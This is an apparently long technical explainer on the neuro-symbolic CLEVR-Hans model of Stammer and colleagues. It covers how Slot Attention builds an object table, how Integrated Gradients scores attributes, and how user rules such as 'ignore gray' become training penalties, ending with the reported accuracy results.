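A scene from class 1 might contain a large gray metal cube, a large red rubber cylinder, a small blue metal sphere and a small green rubber cube. The model should pick class 1 because of the large cube and the large cylinder.

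### Splitting the image into slots

The first module, the concept encoder, starts with a small convolutional network that turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. Each vector is a list of numbers describing one patch of the image and its position. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a module that sorts these vectors into groups, ideally one per object. In the paper's CLEVR experiments, the grid was 32 by 32, so the module sorted 1,024 vectors.

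Each group has a slot, a vector that summarizes what belongs to it. Stammer and colleagues used ten slots because a CLEVR scene has at most ten objects. The slots start as random vectors drawn from the same distribution, and the module then refines them in three rounds. Each round begins by measuring how well every feature vector i matches every slot k:

M(i, k) = key(feature i) · query(slot k) / √D

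Here "key" and "query" are learned linear maps that bring features and slots to a common length D, which is 64 in this network. The module then turns the matches into attention values with a softmax, a function that makes a list of numbers positive and scales them so that they add up to 1:

attention(i, k) = exp(M(i, k)) / Σ_l exp(M(i, l))

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the attention values at each place in the image add up to 1 across the ten slots, and one slot's value can rise only if the total for the others falls. For example, if three slots have matches of 3, 1 and 1 at one place, their attention values are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the first match rises to 5, the values become about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, even though the other two matches are unchanged.

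To finish the round, the module computes an attention-weighted average of the feature vectors for each slot, and a small recurrent network merges this average with the slot's old contents. A slot that starts with a slight advantage on the gray cube takes in more of the cube's features, matches the cube better in the next round, and gradually displaces the other slots from it. When Locatello and colleagues applied the softmax across image locations instead of across slots, as ordinary attention does, the slots no longer influenced one another and performance fell considerably.

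All slots share the same learned maps, so any slot can hold any object. Which slot ends up with the cube depends partly on the slots' random starting values.

### Reading attributes into the object table

This procedure doesn't define what an object is. Locatello and colleagues point out that the module could just as well group an image by color or by region, depending on the training task. Here the task is to predict every object's attributes. For each slot, the same small network outputs scores for CLEVR's 15 attribute values, along with three coordinates and a score for whether the slot contains an object.

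The training images come from the original CLEVR set with complete labels, but the labels aren't matched to slots. If the first label describes the cylinder and the first slot holds the cube, comparing them in order would count a correct answer as an error. Empty labels fill the list when a scene has fewer than ten objects, so ten slots can be paired with ten labels in 3,628,800 ways. The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the pairing with the smallest total error, and training reduces that error. This is called set prediction because the target is a set of objects in no particular order.

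Locatello and colleagues scored their network's predictions with average precision, a detection metric that here counts an object as correct only if its color, shape, size and material are all predicted correctly. The network reached 94.3% on CLEVR when position was ignored. The score fell to 86.7% when the predicted position also had to be within one unit of the true one, on a ground plane with coordinates from −3 to 3. It fell to 56.0% within half a unit and 10.8% within a quarter of a unit.

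The mistakes were more common in crowded scenes. In one scene with ten objects, the network mistook a small purple sphere for a cyan one after three rounds of attention, but corrected this after a fourth. Stammer and colleagues trained their own copy of the network on CLEVR, so their error rates may differ, but these figures suggest that the encoder predicts attributes much more reliably than exact positions.

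They then rounded the encoder's output, setting the highest-scoring value of each attribute to 1 and the others to 0. A slot with scores of 0.8 for gray and 0.1 for brown becomes simply gray. The result is the object table. For the example scene, the occupied rows might look like this, leaving out the coordinates:

| Slot | Shape | Size | Material | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sphere | Small | Metal | Blue |
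| 3 | Cube | Large | Metal | Gray |
| 6 | Cube | Small | Rubber | Green |
| 9 | Cylinder | Large | Rubber | Red |

In the version that the model uses, each possible value has a column of its own. Slot 3 has a 1 under "cube", "large", "metal" and "gray", and a 0 under the other eleven attribute values. (The description of the rounding names shape, size and color but not material, so the material columns may have kept their decimals.)

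Rounding the encoder's scores makes the table easy to read, but it also blocks part of the training signal. A slight change in the score for gray usually doesn't change the rounded value, so errors in the predicted class provide no gradient for improving that score. Stammer and colleagues describe their architecture as trainable end to end, but in their experiments they pretrained the encoder on attribute labels.

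The approach doesn't require rounding. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* keeps the decimals, treats them as the probabilities of facts such as "object 3 is red", and applies logical rules to them.

### Predicting the class from unordered rows

The second module, the reasoning module, has to give the same answer regardless of row order. The cube may be in row 3 the first time the model processes an image and in row 7 the next, because the slots start with random values. A network that read the table as one long list would have separate weights for "gray in row 3" and "gray in row 7". The large cube and the large cylinder can occupy 90 combinations of rows, so the network would have to learn the class rule for each one. A correction for gray in one row might also have no effect on gray in another.

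*Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) calls the required property permutation invariance, meaning that reordering the inputs doesn't change the output. A simple way to achieve this is to run the same small network on every row, add up the results and compute the class from the sum. In theory this can represent any continuous function that ignores order, but it processes each row independently before summing. That makes it harder to learn rules about how objects relate, such as requiring a cyan object in front of two red ones.

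Each of the Set Transformer's first two layers updates every row with a weighted mixture of all the rows. The weight given to each row depends on its contents and those of the row being updated. The cube's row can then also encode that the scene contains a large cylinder. Another layer combines the rows into one vector by a weighted average with learned weights, and a final layer turns this vector into a score for each class. The order of the rows in the table doesn't affect the scores, because reordering them only reorders the outputs of the first two layers, and the average is the same in any order.

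Learned weights help because most objects in a scene have nothing to do with its class. Lee and colleagues showed this benefit on a toy task, predicting the largest number in a set. A network that averaged its inputs with equal weights was off by 2.13 on average, while the Set Transformer, which learns its weights, was off by 0.21. A network with the maximum built in did slightly better, at 0.14, but only because its designers knew which operation the task needed.

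### Scoring the entries with Integrated Gradients

Every input to the Set Transformer has a name, but the rule it has learned is spread over thousands of internal numbers. Finding out which entries of the table mattered therefore requires an explanation method.

The input gradient can be zero for an important entry. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same can happen when a classifier is already certain of its answer, because its output can be flat there too.

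Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input that stands for the absence of information and moves in a straight line to the actual input, averaging the gradient along the way. For entry j of a table z, with baseline b and class score F, the score is

IG_j(z) = (z_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(z − b))/∂z_j dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual table. A computer approximates the integral by averaging over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5% of the exact value. Stammer and colleagues used a table of zeros as the baseline, so b_j drops out of the formula.

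Suppose that the score for class 1 depends on only two entries in the row of the large cube, c for "cube" and g for "gray":

F(c, g) = 0.2c + 0.8cg

A gray cube gets a score of 1 and a cube of any other color only 0.2, so this model relies heavily on the shortcut. For the gray cube, both entries are 1, and on the line from the baseline both equal α. The gradient with respect to c is 0.2 + 0.8g, and with respect to g it is 0.8c. The two scores are therefore

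IG_cube = ∫₀¹ (0.2 + 0.8α) dα = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6

IG_gray = ∫₀¹ 0.8α dα = 0.4

The scores add up to 1, the difference between the output for the gray cube and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds in general. Each score can therefore be read as a share of the output. The plain gradients at the gray cube, 1.0 and 0.8, can't be read this way because they add up to 1.8.

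However, an attribute's share isn't the same as the effect of removing it. Removing gray from this cube would lower the output by 0.8, twice gray's score of 0.4, because the term 0.8cg needs both attributes and the method splits it equally between them. A user who saw only the scores might conclude that the model relies mostly on shape.

Credit can also be split among the inputs in other ways. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two methods on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input half. They acknowledge that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

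They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, later proved that the method is unique under each of four sets of conditions. Integrated Gradients is therefore a well-founded choice for anyone who accepts one of these sets, but its scores still depend on a convention.

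Because the baseline is all zeros, the formula multiplies each gradient by the entry's value, so the explanation scores only the attributes that an object has. For a red cube, c is 1 and g is 0, so "cube" gets 0.2 and "gray" gets 0. The model's output is low because gray is missing, but the explanation can't show this. A user is therefore more likely to notice the shortcut in a scene where it works than in one where it leads to a mistake.

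Zero is also an odd baseline for coordinates. The encoder scales positions to between 0 and 1, so zero marks one edge of the scene, not the absence of a position. If an object is near that edge, its coordinate gets a score close to zero, however much its position matters to the prediction.

Finally, the line from the baseline to the table passes through objects that are half gray and half a cube. The Set Transformer was trained on few such inputs, because its training tables contain mostly zeros and ones, but its behavior on them still affects the scores.

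### Keeping only the positive scores

A score can be negative if an entry counts against the class. Stammer and colleagues wanted to keep only the evidence in favor of the prediction, but the equation in their published paper takes the minimum of each score and zero, which would keep only the negative scores. The text around it asks for positive importance, so the equation should use the maximum:

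e_j = max(IG_j(z), 0)

The printed version also sums the results over all entries. That must be another mistake, because the sum would be a single number for the whole table, but the method compares the explanation with the user's feedback entry by entry.

Setting negative entries to 0 simplifies the explanation, but the entries no longer satisfy completeness, which requires them to add up to the change in the output. If the metal of the small blue sphere lowers the score for class 1, its entry becomes 0 and the remaining entries add up to more than that change.

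Training can penalize these scores just as it can penalize input gradients. To do this, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting changed one line in Captum, a software library of explanation methods, so that it kept the gradients of the explanations.

### Finding the objects in the image

The scores are listed by attribute in numbered rows, and a user needs to know which object each row describes. Slot Attention already provides this information, because its attention values give each row a map of how strongly the corresponding slot drew on each place in the image.

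In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, these maps followed the objects' outlines fairly well, although the training labels contained no outlines. The maps scored 0.78 on a scale where 0 is a random grouping and 1 is a perfect one. Stammer and colleagues note that getting a matching picture is less straightforward with earlier neuro-symbolic models, which found objects with a separate detector and processed them one by one.

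To build the picture, the method takes the highest attribute score in each row and selects the slots where it reaches a threshold t. It then adds up their maps:

picture(i) = Σ attention(i, k), over all slots k whose highest score is at least t

Suppose the cube in slot 3 has scores of 0.45 for "gray", 0.15 for "large", 0.10 for "cube" and 0 for "metal", and no score in any other row is above 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the method selects only slot 3, and the picture highlights the large cube. The user can see that the cylinder is missing, though it is half of the class rule. With a threshold of 0.04, the cylinder might appear as well. The picture therefore depends on the chosen threshold, but users can also select the objects by hand.

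The picture is brighter in some places than others only because the threshold excludes some slots. Attention sums to 1 over the slots at every location, so if every slot passed, the picture would be equally bright everywhere.

### Separate scores for "large", "cube" and "gray"

If the scores for "gray" and "cube" in slot 3 were swapped, the method would select the same slot and draw the same picture. Like a heat map, the picture can't be used to distinguish these cases, but the table of scores can. Stammer and colleagues include an example in which the attribute scores show that the model is relying on gray, which isn't clear from the picture alone.

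However, the scores don't show what rule the model follows. High values for "large" and "cube" in the same row could mean that the model requires both or that it adds up separate evidence for each. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses. Relations are even harder to explain because the table has no column for "in front of". The reasoning module must infer this relation from the coordinates, so the explanation can only score the coordinates, which mean little to most users.

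The table's columns come from a vocabulary of attributes fixed in advance. In CLEVR this vocabulary is complete, because the program that draws the scenes uses the same list. If the shortcut were a scratch on the cube, the table would have no column for it. The reasoning module couldn't use the scratch directly, because its only input is the table, but it also couldn't learn a class defined by scratches. A scratch could still affect the prediction if it made the encoder wrongly record the cube's material as "rubber".

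The explanation also depends on the encoder identifying the objects' attributes correctly. If the encoder mistakes a gray cube for a brown one, the explanation will give a score to "brown", and a user who objects to gray will find nothing to correct. Stammer and colleagues assumed nearly perfect readings, which is reasonable for an encoder trained on tens of thousands of fully labeled scenes drawn by the same program. Few other image collections have such labels. Some later encoders, such as *Neural Concept Binder*, learn concepts without labels, but then somebody has to find out what each concept means, and even a column with a familiar name may not represent the attribute it is named after.

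Slot Attention has become a standard way to split images into objects, according to *QASA* (2026). Some of its successors reconstruct the features of large pretrained networks instead of pixels, to handle photographs better. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still finds that existing versions react too strongly to low-level features and capture contours and shapes only to a limited extent. This is a problem for a table whose columns are supposed to keep color and shape separate.

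## How does a rule such as "ignore gray" become a training penalty?

Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, points out that gradient penalties are of limited use when people can't express what they want in terms of the model's inputs. "Ignore gray" can't be expressed well in pixels, but the object table has a column for gray. A program can therefore mark the entries the user wants the model to ignore, measure how much they contribute to the prediction, and add that amount to the training loss.

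### From a statement to a mask

A mask over the object table is a second table of the same size, filled with zeros and ones. For "ignore gray", the mask has ones in all ten rows of the gray column and zeros everywhere else.

A statement about a particular object takes more work because the rows have no fixed order. For "ignore the large cube's color", the program looks for rows with a 1 under both "large" and "cube", then marks the eight color entries in those rows. The program has to rebuild this mask each time the model processes the image.

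Stammer and colleagues write the user's statements as logical rules. A rule can apply to one image, to all images of a class, or to the whole data set, and the mask for image i combines all three kinds:

A_i = A_i(this image) OR A_i(its class) OR A_i(all images)

An entry is 1 if at least one rule marks it, so no rule can remove a mark made by another. Suppose a user first says that metal never matters, then notices that class 2 requires a metal cube. Adding an exception doesn't help, because the first rule still marks the cube's metal. The user has to replace the first rule with a narrower one. Teso and colleagues describe conflicts between rules as a general problem with rule-based feedback, and say that experts need some way to resolve them.

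The mask also contains less information than the rule behind it. The rule "a large cube and a large cylinder" becomes four marked entries, two in each object's row, but the mask doesn't record that the scene must contain both objects. For "a cyan object in front of two red objects", the mask can mark colors and coordinates but not the relation between them. The model still has to learn from the class labels how the marked entries combine.

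### When the user says what should count

In most of their experiments, Stammer and colleagues simulated a user who marks the relevant attributes. The penalty has the same form as the one they used for heat maps, with table entries in place of image locations:

penalty = λ · (1/N) · Σ_i Σ_d (A_id − e_id)²

- N is the number of images, i picks out one image, and d picks out one entry of its table.
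- A_id is 1 if the user says that the entry should count, and 0 otherwise.
- e_id is the entry's explanation score, computed with Integrated Gradients and set to 0 if negative.
- λ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the large cube in the example scene has scores of 0.45 for "gray", 0.15 for "large" and 0.10 for "cube". The cylinder has 0.05 for "large" and 0.05 for "cylinder", and all other scores are 0. The user marks "large" and "cube" in the cube's row and "large" and "cylinder" in the cylinder's row. With λ left out, the penalty for this image is

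0.45² + 0.85² + 0.90² + 0.95² + 0.95² ≈ 3.54

Gray contributes only 0.20 of this penalty. The rest comes from relevant attributes whose scores are too low, so the penalty mostly pushes the model toward the true rule rather than away from the shortcut.

The target may also be impossible to reach. Integrated Gradients scores add up to a change in the model's output. If that output is a probability, the change is at most 1, but the user has asked for four scores of 1. The model could produce them only if negative scores elsewhere offset the excess. Unless the program rescales the scores first, the mask is better understood as the direction in which training should push the scores than as values they can reach.

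The 0s in this mask matter as much as the 1s. If the user forgets to mark "cylinder", its target is 0, and the penalty trains the model to ignore half of the class rule.

### When the user says what should not count

For "ignore gray", Stammer and colleagues switched to the gradient penalty of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez and applied it to the object table:

penalty = λ · Σ_i Σ_d ( A_id · ∂/∂z_id Σ_k log p_ik )²

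- z_id is entry d in the table of image i.
- A_id is now 1 if the user says that the entry should not count.
- p_ik is the probability that the model gives to class k for image i, and log is the natural logarithm.
- ∂/∂z_id is the gradient, which measures how fast the sum of the logarithms changes as the entry changes.

An unmarked entry adds nothing to this penalty, so a zero only means that the user has no objection.

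Ross and colleagues found that the gradient of the log-probabilities worked better in practice than the gradient of the probabilities. Summing over all classes also gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the boundary between classes.

A user can also give positive feedback by penalizing every input except the relevant ones. Ross and colleagues tried this on their five-by-five images, which a network can classify by either of two rules. When they penalized every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalizing only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suspect that the remaining rule is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in color in 24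 ways, while four corners can match in only four. Correctly telling a model to ignore an input can therefore make it less accurate if there is too little data to learn the alternative rule.

Training with the gradient penalty takes an extra step: the program has to calculate how the gradient itself would change if it adjusted the network's internal numbers, which means differentiating twice. The technique is older than its use for explanations. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients*, trace it to a 1992 method called double backpropagation, which penalized the gradients of all inputs to make a network less sensitive to small changes. The mask restricts that penalty to the inputs a user has named.

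### Combining visual and symbolic feedback

A user of the neuro-symbolic model can correct both the picture, by marking regions, and the table, by marking attributes. Stammer and colleagues' full loss has a term for each:

loss = classification error + μ · Σ_i r(visual mask, heat map) + (1 − μ) · Σ_i r(symbolic mask, attribute scores)

r stands for either of the two penalties, and μ sets the balance between the two kinds of feedback. With μ = 1 only the visual corrections count, and with μ = 0 only the symbolic ones. The classification error is the usual cross-entropy, which for one image is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct class.

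Stammer and colleagues corrected only the attribute scores, setting μ to 0, because earlier work had already shown how to correct heat maps.

### A model with two inputs

A small logistic model shows why the penalty can succeed where the labels can't. It has one input for "gray" and one for "cube", each either 0 or 1, and predicts the probability of the class as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_gray · gray + w_cube · cube + b)))

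In training, the two attributes always occur together. Every scene in the class has both, and every other scene has neither.

The cross-entropy then depends only on b and on the sum of the two weights. With both weights at 3 and b at −3, the model gives a gray cube a probability of 0.95. Weights of 0 and 6, or 7 and −1, give the same result, so the ordinary training loss is the same for all three pairs. If both weights start equal, they stay equal, because the two inputs are identical in every training scene and so each update changes both weights by the same amount.

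The difference appears only in scenes that the training data doesn't contain:

| | w_gray = 3, w_cube = 3 | w_gray = 0, w_cube = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray cube (in training) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Neither gray nor a cube (in training) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Red cube | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gray sphere | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Gradient penalty on "gray", at the gray cube | 7.37 | 0 |
| Squared-error penalty, at the gray cube | 0.50 | 0.01 |

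To compute the gradient penalty, note that the two classes have probabilities p and 1 − p. If "gray" increases slightly, log p changes at the rate (1 − p) · w_gray, and log(1 − p) changes at the rate −p · w_gray. The sum is

(1 − 2p) · w_gray

For the gray cube with equal weights, this is (1 − 1.905) · 3 ≈ −2.72, and its square is 7.37. When all the weight is on "cube", w_gray is 0 and so is the penalty.

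The scene with neither attribute also has a penalty of 7.37 under equal weights, although nothing in it is gray. The gradient depends on what would happen if something became gray, so a rule applied to all images also affects those without gray objects. Integrated Gradients, by contrast, would give "gray" a score of 0 in that scene.

The squared-error penalty favors the same solution. With equal weights, "gray" and "cube" each get a score of 0.45 at the gray cube. Their targets are 0 and 1, so the penalty is 0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.50. After the shift, the scores are 0 and 0.91, and the penalty is about 0.01.

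In this example, the model can ignore "gray" without fitting the labels any worse. The cross-entropy stays the same as long as the weights add up to 6, while the gradient penalty is 0.82 · w_gray², so even a very small λ favors a weight of 0 for "gray". The labels and the feedback conflict only if the marked attribute carries information that the other inputs don't.

### Where the gradient penalty vanishes

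The factor (1 − 2p) is zero when p is 0.5. With equal weights, the model gives a red cube a probability of 0.5, so the penalty there is zero, even though a change in "gray" would affect the probability most at this point.

Ross and Doshi-Velez's interpretation of the penalty explains this. They call it a penalty on "certainty sensitivity", because the sum of the log-probabilities measures how far the prediction is from giving every class the same probability. When the model predicts that all classes are equally likely, that distance is at its minimum, so a small change in any input barely affects it.

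Other choices of what to differentiate have different blind spots. *Deep Relevance Regularization* uses a related penalty to classify tumors from mass spectrometry data. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019) shows that the gradient of a two-class probability contains the factor p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and fades as the model becomes certain. It recommends using the logits, which are the scores before the model converts them to probabilities. For the logistic model with equal weights, the three versions give the following penalties on "gray":

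| Differentiated quantity | Gray cube (p = 0.95) | Red cube (p = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the class | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | 7.37 | 0 |
| Logit | 9 | 9 |

A weak penalty on uncertain images isn't necessarily a disadvantage. *Deep Relevance Regularization* argues against penalizing probabilities because the penalty is strongest on training images that the model still classifies badly, which need the most flexibility. Images that it already classifies well can tolerate a tighter restriction. By that argument, the sum of log-probabilities distributes the penalty better, because its penalty is weak while the model is uncertain and grows as the model becomes confident.

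CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes, and the penalty is zero when the model gives all three the same probability. It can also be zero when the model gives classes 1 and 2 the same probability and gray raises the logit for class 1 by as much as it lowers the logit for class 2, because the two effects cancel.

### How strong should the penalty be?

A model can reduce the gradient penalty by making less certain predictions instead of ignoring gray. In the logistic model, weights of 3 and −3 with b = 0 give every training scene a probability of 0.5. The penalty is then zero, although "gray" still has a weight of 3. The cross-entropy prevents this if it has enough influence on training, because it is 0.69 per scene when every probability is 0.5 and 0.05 for the model that uses only "cube". If λ is very large, that difference has little effect on training.

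Ross and colleagues found that the network performed no better than guessing when λ was too high. In his thesis, Ross describes a similar failure in a simple problem with two inputs and a penalty on all gradients. When the penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, training drove the model's gradients to zero in some regions, usually near the edges of the training data. A penalty on curvature, meaning how fast the gradients themselves change, gave more sensible results in the same situation. But calculating curvature exactly multiplies the computation required by the number of inputs.

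When the validation images contain the confounder, validation accuracy may be highest with λ at zero, so it isn't a useful guide for choosing λ. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size. A rough match is enough, since accuracy hardly fell when the two differed by a factor of ten. They used λ = 1,000 in most of their experiments.

Stammer and colleagues used a λ of 1,000 for positive feedback on CLEVR-Hans3 but only 10 on CLEVR-Hans7, without explaining the difference. The λ of 20 they used for "ignore gray" isn't comparable with either value, because the gradient penalty has different units and is summed over the images instead of averaged.

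### How far should a rule reach?

For their experiment with a global rule on CLEVR-Hans3, Stammer and colleagues used "ignore gray". Their broader example of feedback, "never focus on the color to make your decision", is correct in the scenario where they introduce it, but on CLEVR-Hans3 it would also penalize using the blue and yellow that define the third class. Without color, that class's rule becomes "a large sphere and a small sphere", which many scenes in the other classes also satisfy.

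| Rule | Entries marked in each image | Effect on CLEVR-Hans3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never use color | All 8 color columns in all 10 rows | Penalizes the gray shortcut, but also the true rule for class 3 |
| Ignore gray | The gray column in all 10 rows | Leaves every true rule intact |
| Ignore the large cube's color in class 1 | 8 color entries in the cube's row, in class 1 only | Leaves all other uses of color alone, but needs the right row |
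| Ignore the small sphere's material in class 2 | 2 material entries in the sphere's row, in class 2 only | Keeps the cube's metal, which is part of the true rule |

If the user chooses the broadest rule, the outcome depends on λ, because the penalty discourages the use of color without forbidding it. If λ is small, the model may keep using color for class 3 despite the penalty, but if λ is large, it loses the information it needs for that class.

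"Ignore gray" doesn't cover the metal sphere in class 2. It also leaves a gap in class 1, because a model can still infer that an object is gray if it has none of the other seven colors.

A rule for metal has to name the object as well as the attribute. Ross and colleagues gave each training example its own mask to handle a similar problem. A single list of irrelevant inputs for the whole data set assumes that an input is equally irrelevant in every example, but many inputs matter only in particular examples.

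Dreyer and colleagues penalized a direction in a network's hidden layer, and their method has the same limitation. The direction has no separate entries for individual objects, so a user can penalize brightness throughout an image but not the brightness of one object.

A rule can also be too narrow. A rule for objects "in class 1" can be applied during training because the labels are available then. But it has no effect on training images of classes 2 and 3, where large red cubes also appear, and the model may still learn from those images that a large red cube is evidence against class 1. "Ignore the color of large cubes in every image" would cover those images too. It is just as safe, because no class in CLEVR-Hans3 depends on the color of a large cube.

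Any rule about a particular object also depends on finding the right row. If the program applies the rule to the predicted table, it doesn't need the true list of objects, but an encoder error can put the mask in the wrong place. For example, if the encoder records the large cube as small, a rule about large cubes marks nothing in the cube's row. If the feedback refers to the true list of objects, the program must first match each object to a slot, as it does when training the encoder. This can discourage comparisons between methods. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) tests its own method on CLEVR-Hans3 but leaves out competing methods because they would need this matching step to compute their loss and accuracy.

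### What each kind of feedback requires of the user

Pixel masks require the most drawing, since each of the 9,000 training images in CLEVR-Hans3 needs its own. Teso and colleagues note that marking relevant pixels takes more effort than giving a label, and that most projects have a tight annotation budget. A mistake in correcting an explanation also does more damage than a wrong label, because the correction carries more information. An interactive user can save some work by correcting only the faults that the model shows.

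A user can mark all the relevant attributes without drawing anything, but has to know a lot about the task. Stammer and colleagues simulated a user who knows the task completely and always gives the correct class rule. A real user who knew that much could almost write the classifier by hand. Positive feedback is therefore easiest to justify when a person can recognize the relevant attributes but can't state exactly how they combine.

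To say "ignore gray", the user needs to know only that gray is irrelevant, not the full rule for any class. But they do have to notice the shortcut, and correcting one shortcut may reveal another. For example, a user who has corrected the model's reliance on the gray cube might find in the next round that it relies on the metal sphere.

Stammer and colleagues call correcting one image at a time "very tedious" when the corrections don't carry over to other images. A global rule avoids this because one statement covers all 9,000 training images. According to Teso and colleagues, people can also predict the effect of editing a rule more easily than the effect of changing a feature's importance or adding a training example. But an error in a rule such as "never use color" affects every image in the set, while a badly drawn mask affects only one.

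Teso and colleagues describe an early email-sorting system, EluciDebug, that shows users which words its classifier uses and lets them raise or lower the weight of each one. This is possible because the classifier is simple enough to have a separate weight for each word. The Set Transformer has no single weight for gray, and even in the logistic model, changing one weight by hand wouldn't be enough. Lowering w_gray from 3 to 0 reduces the probability for a gray cube from 0.95 to 0.5, because the weight for "cube" is still only 3. The penalty works better because training can raise the weight for "cube" at the same time.

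With a penalty, the user can't be sure how far the model will follow the correction. Teso and colleagues include always honoring feedback among their design principles for interactive systems, since people may stop giving feedback if nothing seems to happen. After retraining, gray may still have a small score, and the user has to decide whether to increase λ.

Ross and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't require the user to name the shortcut. It trains a model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains another model with a penalty on the marked inputs. After several rounds, an expert can compare the models and choose the one that relies on the most sensible inputs. On the digits with gray corner patches, a single round of penalties restored accuracy to the level reached on clean digits.

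This could go wrong with the gray cube. If the logistic model gives "gray" and "cube" equal weights, their gradients are equally large, so the method would mark both and leave the next model no unmarked input to use. In a full CLEVR-Hans scene, the next model could still use the cylinder, but the automatic mask would again penalize the cube's shape along with its color. Penalizing only the color requires someone who knows that the class depends on cubes and not on gray.

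## How well did the penalty work on CLEVR-Hans?

Stammer and colleagues tested two kinds of feedback on the neuro-symbolic model. In the main experiment, a simulated user supplied the complete class rules, and test accuracy rose clearly on both data sets. In a smaller experiment, the user said only "ignore gray", which improved performance on class 1 but seems to have worsened it on the other two classes.

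Every result is an average over five training runs with different random starting values. The encoder was pretrained, so only the reasoning module had to learn the classes. Each run trained it for 50 passes through the training images.

### Feedback with the complete class rules

| Data set | Penalty | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | No | 98.55% | 81.71% ± 3.09 | 16.84 |
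| CLEVR-Hans3 | Yes | 100.00% | 91.31% ± 3.13 | 8.69 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | No | 96.88% | 90.97% ± 0.91 | 5.91 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Yes | 98.76% | 94.96% ± 0.49 | 3.80 |

(The numbers after ± are standard deviations over the five runs.)

These gains are too large to be due to lucky starting values. Based on five runs with the penalty and five without, the 9.6-point gain on CLEVR-Hans3 is about five times its standard error, and the 4.0-point gain on CLEVR-Hans7 is almost nine times. The penalty cut test errors by more than half on CLEVR-Hans3, from about 410 of the 2,250 images to about 195, and by 44% on CLEVR-Hans7.

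The penalty reduced the gap but didn't remove it. On CLEVR-Hans3, the gap fell from 37% to 19% of what full reliance on the confounders would produce, and on CLEVR-Hans7 it fell from 19% to 12%.

Validation accuracy also rose, by 1.5 points on CLEVR-Hans3 and 1.9 on CLEVR-Hans7. The shortcut still works on the validation images, so ignoring it can't have caused these gains. Something else about the penalized runs must have helped, and on CLEVR-Hans7 it may account for almost half of the improvement in test accuracy.

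The accuracies that Stammer and colleagues published for individual classes show a similar pattern. These seem to come from single runs, since they don't average out to the five-run figures. On CLEVR-Hans7, accuracy rose most in two confounded classes, from 78% to 92% in class 3 and from 78% to 88% in class 1. Class 2, which is also confounded, gained only one percentage point. About a quarter of the total gain came from the four classes whose test images have the same distribution as the training images.

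On CLEVR-Hans3, accuracy on class 1 averaged 52.98% over five runs without the penalty. The class 1 average with the penalty isn't in the paper, but it must be at least 73.9%, because the penalized model averaged 91.31% over the three classes and could have scored at most 100% on each of the other two. Accuracy on class 1 therefore improved by at least about 21 points.

### Did the explanations change too?

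Stammer and colleagues also compared the model's attribute scores with the user's mask on the test images. For each image, they summed the absolute differences over all entries of the object table to get an explanation error. In the earlier example, where "gray" had a score of 0.45 and the four relevant entries had scores between 0.05 and 0.15, the error would be 0.45 + 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.95 = 4.10.

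| CLEVR-Hans3 | Error without penalty | Error with penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 4.99 | 1.37 | 73% |
| Class 1 | 6.57 | 2.37 | 64% |
| Class 2 | 4.58 | 1.09 | 76% |
| Class 3 | 3.81 | 0.68 | 82% |

The error from relevant entries with scores that are too low fell from 2.56 to 0.85. Subtracting this from the total error shows that the rest, which comes from irrelevant entries with scores above zero, fell from 2.43 to 0.52, so the model gave much less credit to attributes outside the class rule.

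The fall in error is unsurprising because the penalty is a squared version of the same difference. But the measurement shows that the change carried over to images the model hadn't trained on.

But the error on the test images barely measures how much the model depends on gray, because gray gets a score only where an object is gray. Only about one in eight of the large cubes in the class 1 test images are. In the other scenes, the cube's gray entry adds nothing to the error, however much the model depends on it. Measuring the error on the validation images, where the cube is always gray, would have been a better test of whether the model stopped using the color.

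The figures also help show whether the scores could reach their targets. A mask for class 3 marks six entries if the scene has one large blue sphere and one small yellow sphere. The error on the relevant entries is only 0.52, so their scores must add up to about 5.5. Shares of a probability can add up to at most 1, so the program probably rescaled the scores or explained some other output.

On CLEVR-Hans7, the explanation error fell by 54%, from 7.26 to 3.35. The reduction was smallest in classes 3 and 5, at 29% each. Stammer and colleagues note that both classes require counting objects with particular attributes, and suspect that the Set Transformer counts poorly.

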